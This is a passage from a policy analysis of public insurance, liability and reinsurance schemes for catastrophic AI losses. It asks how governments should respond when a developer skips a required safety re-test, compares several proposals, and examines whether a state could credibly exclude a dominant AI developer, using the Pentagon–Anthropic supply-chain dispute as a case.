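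Penalties that spare bystanders have a better record. The government excluded the Purdue Frederick executives without taking medicine away from patients, so both *V* and *C* were close to zero. FEMA similarly pays for temporary housing but not for insurable damage, although the six-month window for joining weakens this approach.

Excluding one unit of a company can work if that unit has something to lose, but Pfizer's shell company had nothing to lose. The government could instead have stopped paying for the Pfizer drugs that had close substitutes and kept paying for the others. That would have cost Pfizer income without leaving patients untreated.

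Ready substitutes also make it easier to exclude a whole firm. Andersen's clients could hire another auditor, and many of its partners moved to other accounting firms, whereas patients who needed a patented Pfizer drug might have had no alternative. Bridge banks and planned sales of failed banks likewise provide substitutes. But substitutes can run out, and Andersen's collapse left four very large accounting firms instead of five, which made each survivor harder to exclude.

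## Proposals for public cover of AI losses since 2020 and how they handle breach

If a government writes its rule on breach before any disaster, it can protect victims without having to confront a powerful company at the same time. Several of the main proposals for covering AI losses set out layers, fees and tests in some detail, but include no rule for a developer that has cover, skips a required re-test and then causes a catastrophe.

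### Compulsory insurance with a low ceiling

The European Parliament's resolution *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020), passed by 626 votes to 25, asked the European Commission for a law that would make insurance compulsory for high-risk AI. The attached draft applied to the operators of AI systems, meaning both the business that uses a system and the one that supplies its data and continuous technical support. If a system was on an official list of high-risk uses, its operators would owe damages even if they had been careful, and they would have to insure against that liability.

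The draft capped total compensation for a single operation of an AI system at €2 million for deaths and injuries and €1 million for property damage and certain other economic losses, however many people were harmed. If claims exceeded a cap, each payment would shrink in proportion. For example, if one operation injured 100 people with claims of €200,000 each, each person would get €20,000.

Members of the Parliament rejected using a publicly financed EU fund to fill gaps in insurance. They suggested that national governments set up temporary compensation funds for exceptional events with losses far above the ceiling. Such a fund could also pay people harmed by a dangerous system that was uninsured because it was not yet on the list. The draft did not settle who would finance these funds.

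The Parliament took the EU's motor insurance rules into account, but the draft's article on insurance deals only with the amount of cover, not with whether an insurer could reject a victim's claim because the operator had breached the policy. Courts would therefore have had to decide whether the Court of Justice's motor insurance rulings in favour of victims also applied to AI.

The Commission never proposed this law. It proposed a different directive on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025, as CSIS recounts.

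### A state indemnity with a price on risk

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes a contract between the state and the developer, with no private insurer as intermediary. Anyone who trained a model with more than a set amount of computing power would have to join an "AI Disaster Insurance Program" and pay a fee for each training run. In return, the state would indemnify the developer for disasters that private insurers cannot cover.

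In separate work the same year, Trout argued that developers alone should be liable for AI catastrophes, whether or not they were at fault, because they can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. Victims would then know whom to sue, but a refusal to pay would hurt them more. In the running example, refusal leaves victims $20 billion short. Under ordinary law, some of them could still sue a hospital or bank that had used the model carelessly. Exclusive liability would end those claims, so a state that adopts it has a stronger duty to make sure the developer's cover survives a breach.

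Trout wants the indemnity fee to depend on risk. In the American nuclear programme, the government set a plant's fee by multiplying its maximum power output by a fixed number, which gave the operator no reason to take more care once the plant was built. For AI, Trout would estimate the risk by surveying experts, including the developers, who know things the government does not.

To encourage honest answers, the survey would use a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert answers a question, such as whether a model of a certain size has more than a 1 percent chance of causing a given disaster, and also predicts how the others will answer. Experts then earn more for answers that turn out to be surprisingly common:

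*score = log(actual share of experts who gave the answer / predicted share)*

If 30 percent answer yes and the experts predicted 20 percent, a yes scores about 0.41 and a no scores about −0.13. People tend to think their own view is more common than others expect, so an honest answer has the best expected score as long as most other experts are honest.

Developers also have a reason to lie, because a low estimate of the risk means a low fee. Trout suggests that the state ignore a developer's answers when it calculates that developer's fee, and that independent experts far outnumber developers. He would also fine collusion heavily and reward whistleblowers.

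In the running example, an accurate fee would lead the developer to run the re-test, which recourse cannot do. The re-test cuts the chance of a $50 billion disaster from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, so a fee equal to the expected loss would fall from $500 million to $250 million. That saving is more than the test's $200 million cost. The fee would work even though the owners can lose at most $25 billion in a disaster, because they would pay for the risk in advance.

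But this works only if the fee depends on whether the developer runs the test. Trout recommends a fee for each training run, on a scale that stays fixed between surveys. The developer in the example would already have paid that fee when it changed the finished model and skipped the test. The state could instead charge the higher fee at the start and refund $250 million when the developer files the test result. Trout does not propose such a refund, or say how a breach would affect the indemnity or payments to victims.

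He would spend some of the fees on safety research, using a formula that rewards developers for cooperating. A project would receive the square of the sum of the square roots of developers' contributions to it. If four developers gave $1 million each, the project would get $16 million, $12 million of it from the state. If a single developer gave $4 million, the state would add nothing.

### Why compulsory cover rules out exclusion

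If the law forbids training a large model without public cover, a developer expelled from the scheme cannot legally continue. If it stops, the penalty is in effect a ban on its business, which the state could impose through licensing without withdrawing the insurance. If it continues illegally, the people it injures have no cover unless the state pays them anyway, as the Motor Insurers' Bureau does for victims of uninsured drivers.

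A compulsory scheme therefore has to use other penalties, such as fines, higher fees, recourse or an order to stop a release. Trout's programme includes one such penalty, which would bar a developer that did not take part in the latest survey from training a new frontier model until it had taken part in another. That would be a heavy loss for the developer, but the state could still cover the models already in use.

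A voluntary scheme can exclude a developer that breaches its conditions, but the developer may not mind losing cover. Suppose the state offers to cover the top $30 billion of loss in the running example, and the developer has not run its re-test. The chance of a disaster is 1 percent, so a fair premium is $300 million. Without cover, the owners face a 1 percent chance of losing $25 billion, an average loss of $250 million. If they consider only the expected cost, they will not buy the cover at a fair price, so threatening to withdraw it has no effect. Running the test halves both the fair premium and the owners' average loss, so the cover still costs more than it is worth to them.

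Unless large customers insist on cover, the developers least able to compensate their victims are the most likely to stay out of a voluntary scheme. The state could lower the premium until they joined, but taxpayers would then subsidise them.

### Eligibility and what it leaves open

*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes combining compulsory private insurance, an industry pool and federal reinsurance. The pool would cover recurring, non-catastrophic losses, unlike the nuclear industry's shared layer, which exists for rare accidents. Stetler would oversee developers through "adaptive eligibility criteria", which suggests that the safety requirements could change with the technology.

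Public cover could last until an official ends it, or it could end automatically when the developer stops meeting the eligibility criteria. The difference could be worth $30 billion to victims. Suppose a developer qualifies in January, skips a re-test in March and causes a disaster in April. If only an official can end cover, the developer still had it in April and the state has to pay. If cover ends automatically, it ended in March without anyone noticing, much as a trivial breach of warranty used to end an English insurance policy. A statute that uses eligibility criteria should therefore state that only an official decision can end cover, and only for losses that happen after the decision.

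*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, the July 2026 report by Trout and colleagues, predicts that private markets will cope, under strain, with catastrophes costing up to the low tens of billions of dollars. For larger ones it suggests a mutual owned by frontier developers, a government backstop, shared liability across the industry, and catastrophe bonds. Its 37 authors include employees of insurers, Anthropic and OpenAI, and not all of them endorse everything in it.

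Investors in a catastrophe bond hand over their money at the start, and a trustee holds it. They earn high interest but lose some or all of the money if a defined disaster occurs. The bonds could be useful after a breach, because the money is already set aside and the contract can make payment depend on the disaster alone. But an insurer normally receives the payout, so the contract would have to direct the money to victims. Investors would want a high return for a risk they can hardly assess. In cyber insurance, these bonds supply only about 0.5 percent of the cover.

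For ordinary business policies, Trout and colleagues propose a consequence for poor safety. An insurer would test a client's AI system, give the client time to fix any problems and then test it again. A client that fixed them would keep its terms, while one that did not would pay more or lose its cover at renewal. The penalties would affect future cover but not existing claims. For the catastrophe layers, Trout and colleagues suggest what a government could demand in return for its backstop, but not what should happen when a developer fails to deliver it.

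They also advise insurers to exclude, for now, losses that begin with a failure at an AI model provider, which makes that gap more serious. A hospital's insurer could then refuse to pay for a patient's injury if the fault lay in the underlying model. The patient would depend more on the developer's cover, and would lose more if the state refused to pay.

The law review article *Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies* also takes the nuclear scheme as its model, but covers AI in areas such as health care and self-driving cars. It treats compensating victims as a central purpose. A statute could put that purpose into effect with a rule that a breach does not affect victims' claims.

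### A backstop prepared in stages

In a September 2026 paper for CSIS, Gregory Allen proposes that Congress prepare a federal backstop but put it in place last. The government would first build a database of AI incidents, because without data on losses Congress would be authorising the backstop "in the dark". State and federal officials would also identify which AI losses insurers no longer cover. The federal layer would sit above private insurance and an industry fund, so that developers and insurers still had their own money at risk.

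Allen wants the statute to define in advance which failures of a model qualify, how large the losses must be and who certifies the event. He points to the drug company Merck, which fought its insurers over about $1.4 billion of losses from the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack. The insurers relied on an exclusion for acts of war, and the parties settled only in January 2024, a day before a hearing at New Jersey's highest court.

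The paper does not address breach, so the government could end up using certification to respond to one. A government that was angry with a developer, or short of money, could decline to certify the disaster and leave the victims unpaid without mentioning the skipped re-test. Congress could prevent this by making certification automatic once losses pass a set figure and barring the official from considering what the developer did.

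Some business customers would receive little even if the developer had followed every rule. OpenAI's standard terms limit what it owes a business customer to the fees paid over the previous 12 months, and other developers use similar terms, with an exception for some intellectual property claims. Liability cover pays only what the policyholder owes. If a hospital paid $200,000 in fees and lost $4 million when the model failed, it could claim at most $200,000, however much public money was available. Its patients did not sign the contract, so the limit would not bind them. A scheme meant to protect businesses would have to override such terms or pay businesses directly for their losses.

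### Whether a backstop is needed

Abraham and Sharkey (2026) argue against a backstop in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*. They expect private AI cover to grow as cyber insurance did, and cyber insurance is now a $16.6 billion business in the United States. They recommend treating categories of AI loss separately, because difficulties with other kinds of loss need not affect cover for bodily injury, for example.

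Allen replies that three of his four recommendations would help the private market grow faster by giving insurers better data and reliable audits. He thinks speed matters because cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature. He says the fourth, the backstop, would never pay out, and so would cost nothing, if the optimists are right.

The first reply is convincing, though Fathom, the nonprofit that developed the auditing model Allen recommends, paid for the paper. The second goes too far. If the chance of a disaster is 1 percent a year, a promise to pay the top $30 billion costs the state $300 million a year on average, even if it pays nothing for decades. A developer that gets the promise for free receives a subsidy of that size. Trout and colleagues warn that the American terrorism backstop is a subsidy of this kind and cite evidence that it has created moral hazard.

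The growth of cyber insurance is also little reassurance about the largest losses. Abraham and Sharkey put the whole American cyber market at $16.6 billion, and the $50 billion disaster in the running example would cost about three times that.

Trout and colleagues add that insurers may withdraw after a disaster, just when businesses most need them. They estimate that the attacks of 11 September 2001 cost about $150 billion in today's money, of which deaths and damaged property account for only $56 billion. They attribute most of the total to fear, but insurers added to the cost by excluding terrorism from their policies, which left airlines and builders unable to meet their lenders' insurance requirements.

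This supports having a backstop ready, but it doesn't show how large the backstop should be. Congress could use Abraham and Sharkey's categories to help keep it small, leaving everyday injuries and data leaks to the market and covering only events in which one model harms a great many people or businesses at once.

### Europe's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) addresses victims whom nobody can pay, though it creates no public insurance. It treats software, including AI, as a product. A person harmed by a defective product can claim from its manufacturer by proving the defect, the harm and the link between them, without having to prove carelessness. The rules apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*.

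Under these rules, a manufacturer's breach can help the victim, because the court presumes that a product was defective if it did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. A developer that skipped a re-test required by law could therefore find it harder to defend itself. The presumption would not apply if the re-test was required only by its insurance policy.

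Article 8(5) allows member states to compensate claimants who get nothing because no one is liable, or because the liable companies are insolvent or no longer exist. Member states can use existing national schemes for particular sectors or create new ones, preferably without using public revenue. The article does not bar payment because the manufacturer broke a rule. But it only permits such schemes and does not require them, so a victim in one country might be paid while a victim of the same model in another gets nothing.

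Some countries already have schemes of this general kind. In its text of the directive, the Council of the European Union gives the example of payments to people harmed by medicines that were not defective.

The directive protects only individuals. If the disaster in the running example happened in Europe and companies bore $45 billion of the $50 billion in losses, they would have no claim under it. The directive also does not require manufacturers to carry insurance. Andrea Bertolini, an Italian law professor quoted by CSIS, thinks the reform keeps the limitations that made the 1985 directive "largely ineffective".

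### American bills on liability and audits

In 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, published a model bill for American state legislatures, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*. The bill would make frontier developers liable for catastrophic harm regardless of fault. The harm would have to reach a threshold, such as 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or more than $1 billion of property damage in a year, or significantly disrupt critical infrastructure.

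Victims could sue the developer directly, and contracts could not limit their claims. This would remove the cap on a hospital's claim in the earlier example, if the disaster reached a threshold. If several frontier developers had contributed to the model, each would be liable for the whole loss and could then claim a share from the others. A developer would be liable even if it had run every test, so victims would not have to show that anyone had skipped one.

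But the bill does not require developers to carry insurance or create a compensation fund. If the developer in the running example had no insurance and a court broke it up, its victims would have a valid legal claim to $50 billion but would collect only $10 billion. They would collect more only if a richer developer had also worked on the model.

In Congress, the main proposals concern audits. According to AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, the FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed private auditors who report to federal officials. An earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, would have let a federal official order an extra audit after a major change to a model, with fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation. At the maximum fine for one violation, a developer that skipped the $200 million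 re-test would owe as much as it had saved after 200 days. Fines and audits may prevent some disasters, but they do not set aside money for victims.

Some state bills would use audits to protect developers from lawsuits. An Ohio bill, still in committee in August 2026, would have courts presume that a company is not liable for a harm if a licensed auditor had verified its AI system against that type of risk. To overcome the presumption, a victim would need clear and convincing evidence that the company had committed intentional misconduct, misled the auditor or concealed a serious risk it discovered later. AI Frontiers reports that a similar California bill failed this session.

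Under the Ohio bill, a victim's claim could fail because the developer had once passed an audit, even if it later carelessly skipped a re-test. Public cover would not help, since the developer would owe nothing. Supporters argue that this protection from liability encourages developers to submit to audits. A government could instead offer audited developers lower premiums, which would leave victims' claims intact.

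The law professor Gabriel Weil also objects that under any scheme in which developers choose and pay their own auditors, they could shop around for a friendly one, as companies that sold bonds could with credit rating agencies before the 2008 crisis. Allen answers that the new auditors would need a public licence, and that the Ohio and Connecticut laws he favours would bar their staff from owning shares in the companies they check. These rules would help, but an auditor that reported a skipped re-test could still lose its client.

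### The proposals compared

The table sets out who would pay under each proposal or law and what a breach would do.

| Proposal or law | Who takes part | Who pays | Main conditions | What follows a breach | Are victims still paid? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Parliament, 2020 | Operators of high-risk AI (compulsory) | Private insurers, and temporary national funds if states create them | Insurance up to the ceiling | Insurance article is silent | Unclear, and only up to the ceiling |
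| Trout, 2024 | Developers above a computing threshold (compulsory) | The state, which collects risk-priced fees | A fee for each training run and participation in surveys | No new training after a missed survey; silent on other breaches | Not stated |
| Stetler, 2025 | Frontier developers (private insurance compulsory) | Private insurers, an industry pool and federal reinsurance | Adaptive eligibility criteria | Could affect eligibility | Depends on when eligibility ends |
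| Trout and colleagues, 2026 | Frontier developers | Private insurers, a mutual, bond investors and the state | Security and transparency duties | Silent for the catastrophe layers | Not stated |
| CSIS, 2026 | For Congress to define | Private insurers, an industry fund and the state | Certification of the event; audits under a separate recommendation | Silent | Depends on certification |
| Future of Life Institute, 2026 | Frontier developers (liability only) | The developers | None, because liability does not depend on fault | No effect on victims' claims | Only as far as developers can pay |
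| European Union directive, 2024 | Manufacturers (liability only) | Manufacturers, and national schemes if states use them | Mandatory product safety rules | Can make the victim's claim easier to prove | Individuals only, and not guaranteed if the manufacturer is insolvent |

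## Could a state exclude a dominant AI developer?

Lawmakers could make exclusion the penalty for skipping a re-test, but the owners of a leading developer would fear it only if they thought the government could manage without their company. American prosecutors spared Pfizer from exclusion because patients needed its medicines, and hospitals or armies could come to need an AI developer's models just as much.

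### Too big to fail

In 2025 Trout asked whether the frontier AI industry was becoming too big to fail, meaning so important that a government could not credibly refuse to rescue it. His two conditions are that a disaster is large enough to force an emergency response, and that the government considers the industry vital enough to the economy or national security to prop it up afterwards.

Trout thinks AI already carries risks on that scale, at least until researchers can rule out more of the catastrophes experts warn about, such as AI agents disabling critical infrastructure. He also expects governments to see the industry as increasingly indispensable, because American administrations of both parties have come to treat it that way.

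Even without a bailout, the government could relieve the developer by paying to contain the damage, supporting victims whom the developer should have compensated, or offering cheap loans and generous contracts to help it recover. Each would shift part of the cost of the accident to the public. Trout looked briefly at the *Deepwater Horizon* spill and found little help of this kind, although the companies relied on the government's emergency services.

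A disaster could also turn the public against AI, as Three Mile Island did with nuclear power, and lead to stricter regulation. Trout regards backlash and bailout as partly alternatives, so that the more likely one is, the less likely the other. But Japan had both after the Fukushima accident. It shut down its reactors and put public money into Tepco, the plant's owner, partly so that Tepco could keep compensating victims. Tepco's shareholders lost most of their money but kept their shares. An AI developer could likewise face harsh new rules and still survive on public money.

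Trout's argument is about the industry as a whole. Even if a government needs AI, it might still be able to exclude one developer if others could serve that developer's customers.

### What officials have promised and threatened

OpenAI's plans for data centres and chips would cost more than $1 trillion, according to AFP's *After criticism, OpenAI retracts government guarantee idea* (2025). In early November 2025 the company's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said at a Wall Street Journal event that it was looking for support from banks, private equity and "maybe even governmental" sources to fund the plans. When the interviewer asked what she meant, she described a guarantee "that allows the financing to happen" and makes borrowing cheaper, according to The Blaze.

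OpenAI's chief financial officer soon withdrew the idea of a government backstop. She wrote that the word "backstop" had "muddied the point", in a post quoted by Slashdot's *OpenAI CFO Says Company Isn't Seeking Government Backstop, Clarifying Prior Comment*. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, promised "no federal bailout for AI". Hours later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company did not "have or want government guarantees" for its data centres (Tom's Hardware, 2025). Unnamed officials confirmed that the idea was not under consideration, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025).

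Senator Elizabeth Warren told the White House in a letter that OpenAI had been publicly pressing for wider tax incentives and loan guarantees (Senate Banking Committee, 2025). Two months later she wrote that the company "appears to be privatizing profits" while looking for ways to make the public pay for its failures (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026).

The dispute is only indirect evidence about public reinsurance, because Friar was talking about loans, not compensation for victims. The White House's answer is also weak evidence of what it would do in a crisis. Officials give up nothing by ruling out a bailout when no company needs one, but that promise is hard to keep once a company does, a problem known as time inconsistency.

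A loan guarantee would have made exclusion more expensive for the state. If the state had guaranteed $15 billion of a developer's debt and then caused the developer to default by excluding it, the state would owe the lenders whatever they could not recover from the company.

A year later, the White House changed course on penalties within about five weeks. On 9 October 2026, its new AI task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Eastland, *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, 2026). In November, the task force urged federal agencies to limit developers' regulatory liability for the next 12 months, and possibly longer. Officials feared that the threat of penalties was discouraging companies from reporting incidents (Eastland, *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage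 AI Disclosure*, 2026).

That is a sensible reason, and the advice concerned action by regulators, not victims' lawsuits. But a developer that saw the change could reasonably doubt the next warning.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026, the US government carried out a threat against Anthropic, a leading developer, and labelled it a supply-chain risk. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, under terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon wanted the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic asked for assurances on those two uses, and the government rejected any restrictions, according to *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (Metz, 2026).

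On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the Pentagon's head, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth announced that military contractors could no longer do any business with the company, and he signed the formal designation on 3 March.

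The government's personnel office blocked Claude the same day, and the Treasury removed it within a week. Anthropic feared it would lose several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 if the measures stood. A preliminary ruling in California on 26 March limited the immediate damage.

The designation rested on two laws, so Anthropic challenged it in two courts. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for the company on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for publicly criticising it, had given the company no chance to respond beforehand, and had misapplied a law about sabotage. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Lin added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

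On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result under the other law, a 2018 act on supply-chain security. Two of the three judges held that a company can be a supply-chain risk without any hostile intent. They considered Anthropic's conduct and treated its reasons as irrelevant. The third, Karen Henderson, thought Congress had meant deliberate subversion. She warned that a contractor could now count as a risk just for being willing and able to enforce restrictions the Pentagon considers unreasonable. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in the case, calls the ruling a troubling precedent in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

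Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to the rehearing because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Unless it agrees, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its supply chain.

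The episode is good evidence that a government may be willing to act against a leading developer and can do so within hours. When the appeals court refused in April to suspend the designation, it described the danger to Anthropic as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company".

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic tests only part of what a public reinsurer would have to do. The Pentagon was a customer that stopped buying, and Anthropic could still sell Claude to the public. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop two restrictions on use, whereas a reinsurer would threaten exclusion to make a developer take a precaution. Nobody had been hurt, so no victims were waiting for compensation. The Pentagon also had alternatives, as Hegseth told Anthropic.

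Even so, the government had difficulty cutting ties with Anthropic. The Pentagon gave its units 180 days to remove Claude. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, one of his under secretaries told Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a new contract. In April, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use Mythos, then Anthropic's newest model. The government could have distrusted Anthropic in weapons systems and still wanted its help with cybersecurity, but Lin noted that the government offered no evidence to explain the difference.

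The California ruling also shows why the state should give a developer notice and a hearing before excluding it from a reinsurance scheme, and should base the exclusion on a documented breach. A developer that skipped a re-test required by statute would find it much harder to argue that the state was punishing it for its opinions.

### The European Commission's power

The European Union has a power closer to what a reinsurer would need. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their providers, as The Next Web reported that month. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with $10 billion of turnover could owe up to $300 million, more than the $200 million re-test in the running example.

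Unlike the Pentagon, the Commission would enforce safety rules, and its decision would bind every customer in the EU. It can also act against a single model, so it could remove an untested version and leave older ones on sale.

The power is new, however, and the Commission has a reason to hesitate before using it, because a ban would deprive European businesses of a tool that their American competitors kept. A ban would also not compensate people whom the model had already injured.

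### How easily customers could switch

How quickly a customer can switch models depends on how deeply it has built one into its work. Federal office staff lost access to Claude within days. One of Anthropic's partners switched to a rival's model for a contract with the US drug regulator. But trade associations told the California court that partnerships had been frozen, work had been disrupted, and companies had been forced to redesign products for the government. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before using it, and a replacement would presumably need similar tests. A hospital with a diagnostic system built around one model might need months to switch.

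A customer also needs a rival developer with a good enough model. The Pentagon thought it had plenty of choice, although Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". Customers can also fall back on models that anyone can download, which they can run on their own or rented computers whatever happens to the developer. If these models are weaker than the excluded one, the customer gets lower quality, which matters more for a diagnostic system than for drafting letters.

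Even a rival with an equally good model might not have enough spare chips to serve the excluded developer's millions of users, unless it could take over that developer's computing contracts.

The greater danger may be financial. If a developer with plans on the scale of OpenAI's had to stop, chip makers, builders and lenders would lose business, and investors would lose money. According to Trout, investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion in March 2025, about 75 times its last annual revenue, so most of that value depended on growth that exclusion could end. If excluding one developer led companies to cancel $200 billion of planned spending, and a fifth of that was a lasting loss to the economy, the damage would be $40 billion, the figure assumed in the decision rule for refusing to pay.

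Both numbers are guesses. The damage could be much smaller if customers and chips moved smoothly to rivals, and much larger if investors concluded that other developers would be excluded next. Losses would also spread to the developer's shareholders. Microsoft, for example, had a 27 percent stake in OpenAI in late 2025, according to The Blaze.

### What refusing to pay would have to achieve

Under the decision rule, the state should refuse to pay victims only if the money it saves (*M*) and the future deterrence (*D*) outweigh the cost of unpaid victims (*V*) and the damage to everyone else (*C*). The table applies the rule, in billions of dollars, to the running example under three assumptions about what happens to the developer. As before, each unpaid dollar counts as $1.50.

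| If the state refuses to pay | *M* | *V* | *C* | *D* must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The firm breaks up and customers have no good alternative | 5 | 30 | 40 | 65 |
| The firm breaks up and customers switch easily | 5 | 30 | 5 | 30 |
| The firm keeps operating under new owners | 5 | 7.5 | 0 | 2.5 |

In the last row, the victims collect the firm's full $25 billion value and are only $5 billion short.

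A re-test is worth $250 million to society and costs $200 million, for a net gain of $50 million. For the example set by refusal to be worth $65 billion, it would have to make other developers run 1,300 re-tests that they would otherwise have skipped. To be worth $2.5 billion, it would have to add 50. But refusal costs the owners no more than full recourse does, so if they expect the state to collect, refusal would not lead to any more re-tests. Competition between developers makes refusal less harmful, but it does not give the state a reason to refuse.

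A dominant developer might also belong to a very rich company. Trout thinks Alphabet, Amazon, Meta or Microsoft almost certainly could pay an extra $20 billion. If a parent of that size were liable for the whole $30 billion, the state could pay the victims at once and recover the full amount from the parent, so refusing to pay would only delay the victims' compensation.

### Exclusion with and without a duty to insure

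Ending cover for new models takes nothing from people who are already injured, but it is a weak penalty if the developer may keep operating. The owners in the running example would even gain $50 million, because a fair premium costs them $50 million more than the cover is worth to them.

If the new model has a 1 percent chance of causing the same $50 billion disaster, and the private insurer and the industry pool still cover it, excluding the developer would leave victims $20 billion short, an expected loss of $200 million. Exclusion would also save the developer $50 million, so it would be worse than no penalty.

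A legal duty to insure solves this problem, but ending a developer's cover then amounts to ordering it to shut down, which harms its customers and investors. The owners of a dominant developer could therefore reasonably expect officials to hesitate to end its cover.

The law can make the order less drastic by applying the duty to each model separately. Older models would keep their cover and stay in use, but the developer could not release a new version until it had run the re-test. The table compares the options.

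| Measure | Who bears the cost | What the owners lose | Could a state do it to a dominant developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse victims' claims | Victims | Nothing beyond full recourse | Unlikely |
| End cover for new models but allow their use | People whom the new models injure | Nothing, and they save the premium | Yes, but to little effect |
| Bar new models that have no cover | The developer, and customers who have to wait | Income from the new version | Probably |
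| Bar all operation without cover | The developer, its customers, staff and investors | Possibly the whole company | Only if customers have good substitutes |

Barring a new model can be a severe penalty. Suppose the re-test takes 20 days and the new version would earn an extra $10 million a day. A developer that skips the test gains $75 million, as before, plus $200 million from releasing early. If inspectors catch half of all skipped tests on the day of release, the penalty must exceed $275 million to deter skipping. They could make the developer run the test and then wait another 28 days, since the extra wait would cost it $280 million.

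If the developer were three months ahead of its rivals, the total delay of 48 days would use up more than half of its lead, while its customers kept using the old version. Because the delay would do little harm to others, officials could impose it on a company they would not dare to close.

This works only if the inspectors act before an accident. It also does not stop a developer whose older models are the dangerous ones. In that case the state would have to withdraw those models, and a dominant developer's customers would need an alternative.

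### The risk of a threat that works too well

The strongest reason to make the threat of exclusion credible is that dependence on a developer can grow without it. If developers learn that the government spares any company it cannot replace, they have a reason to become irreplaceable, for instance by making it hard for customers to leave. A government can enforce its rules with little disruption while customers still have good alternatives. If it waits until one company runs the hospitals and the army's logistics, it may no longer be able to make a credible threat of exclusion.

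But officials could also use this power for purposes unrelated to safety. In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic argued that the September ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The Pentagon could cut Anthropic off only from its own business and that of its contractors. Under compulsory insurance, a government in a similar dispute could threaten to withdraw a developer's cover, which would stop the developer from selling to anyone.

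To guard against misuse of the power to bar a model, the statute should list the breaches that justify using it, and give the decision to an inspector whom ministers cannot instruct or dismiss over a single case. The developer should be able to get a court ruling within weeks. These safeguards would also slow an honest inspector, so in an emergency the inspector should be able to stop a release and defend the decision in court afterwards.

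If the state made a mistake, the developer would then lose some weeks of income, which the state could repay. Mistakenly shutting down the whole company would be much harder to remedy, because its engineers and customers could leave before a court ruled, as Arthur Andersen's staff and clients did.
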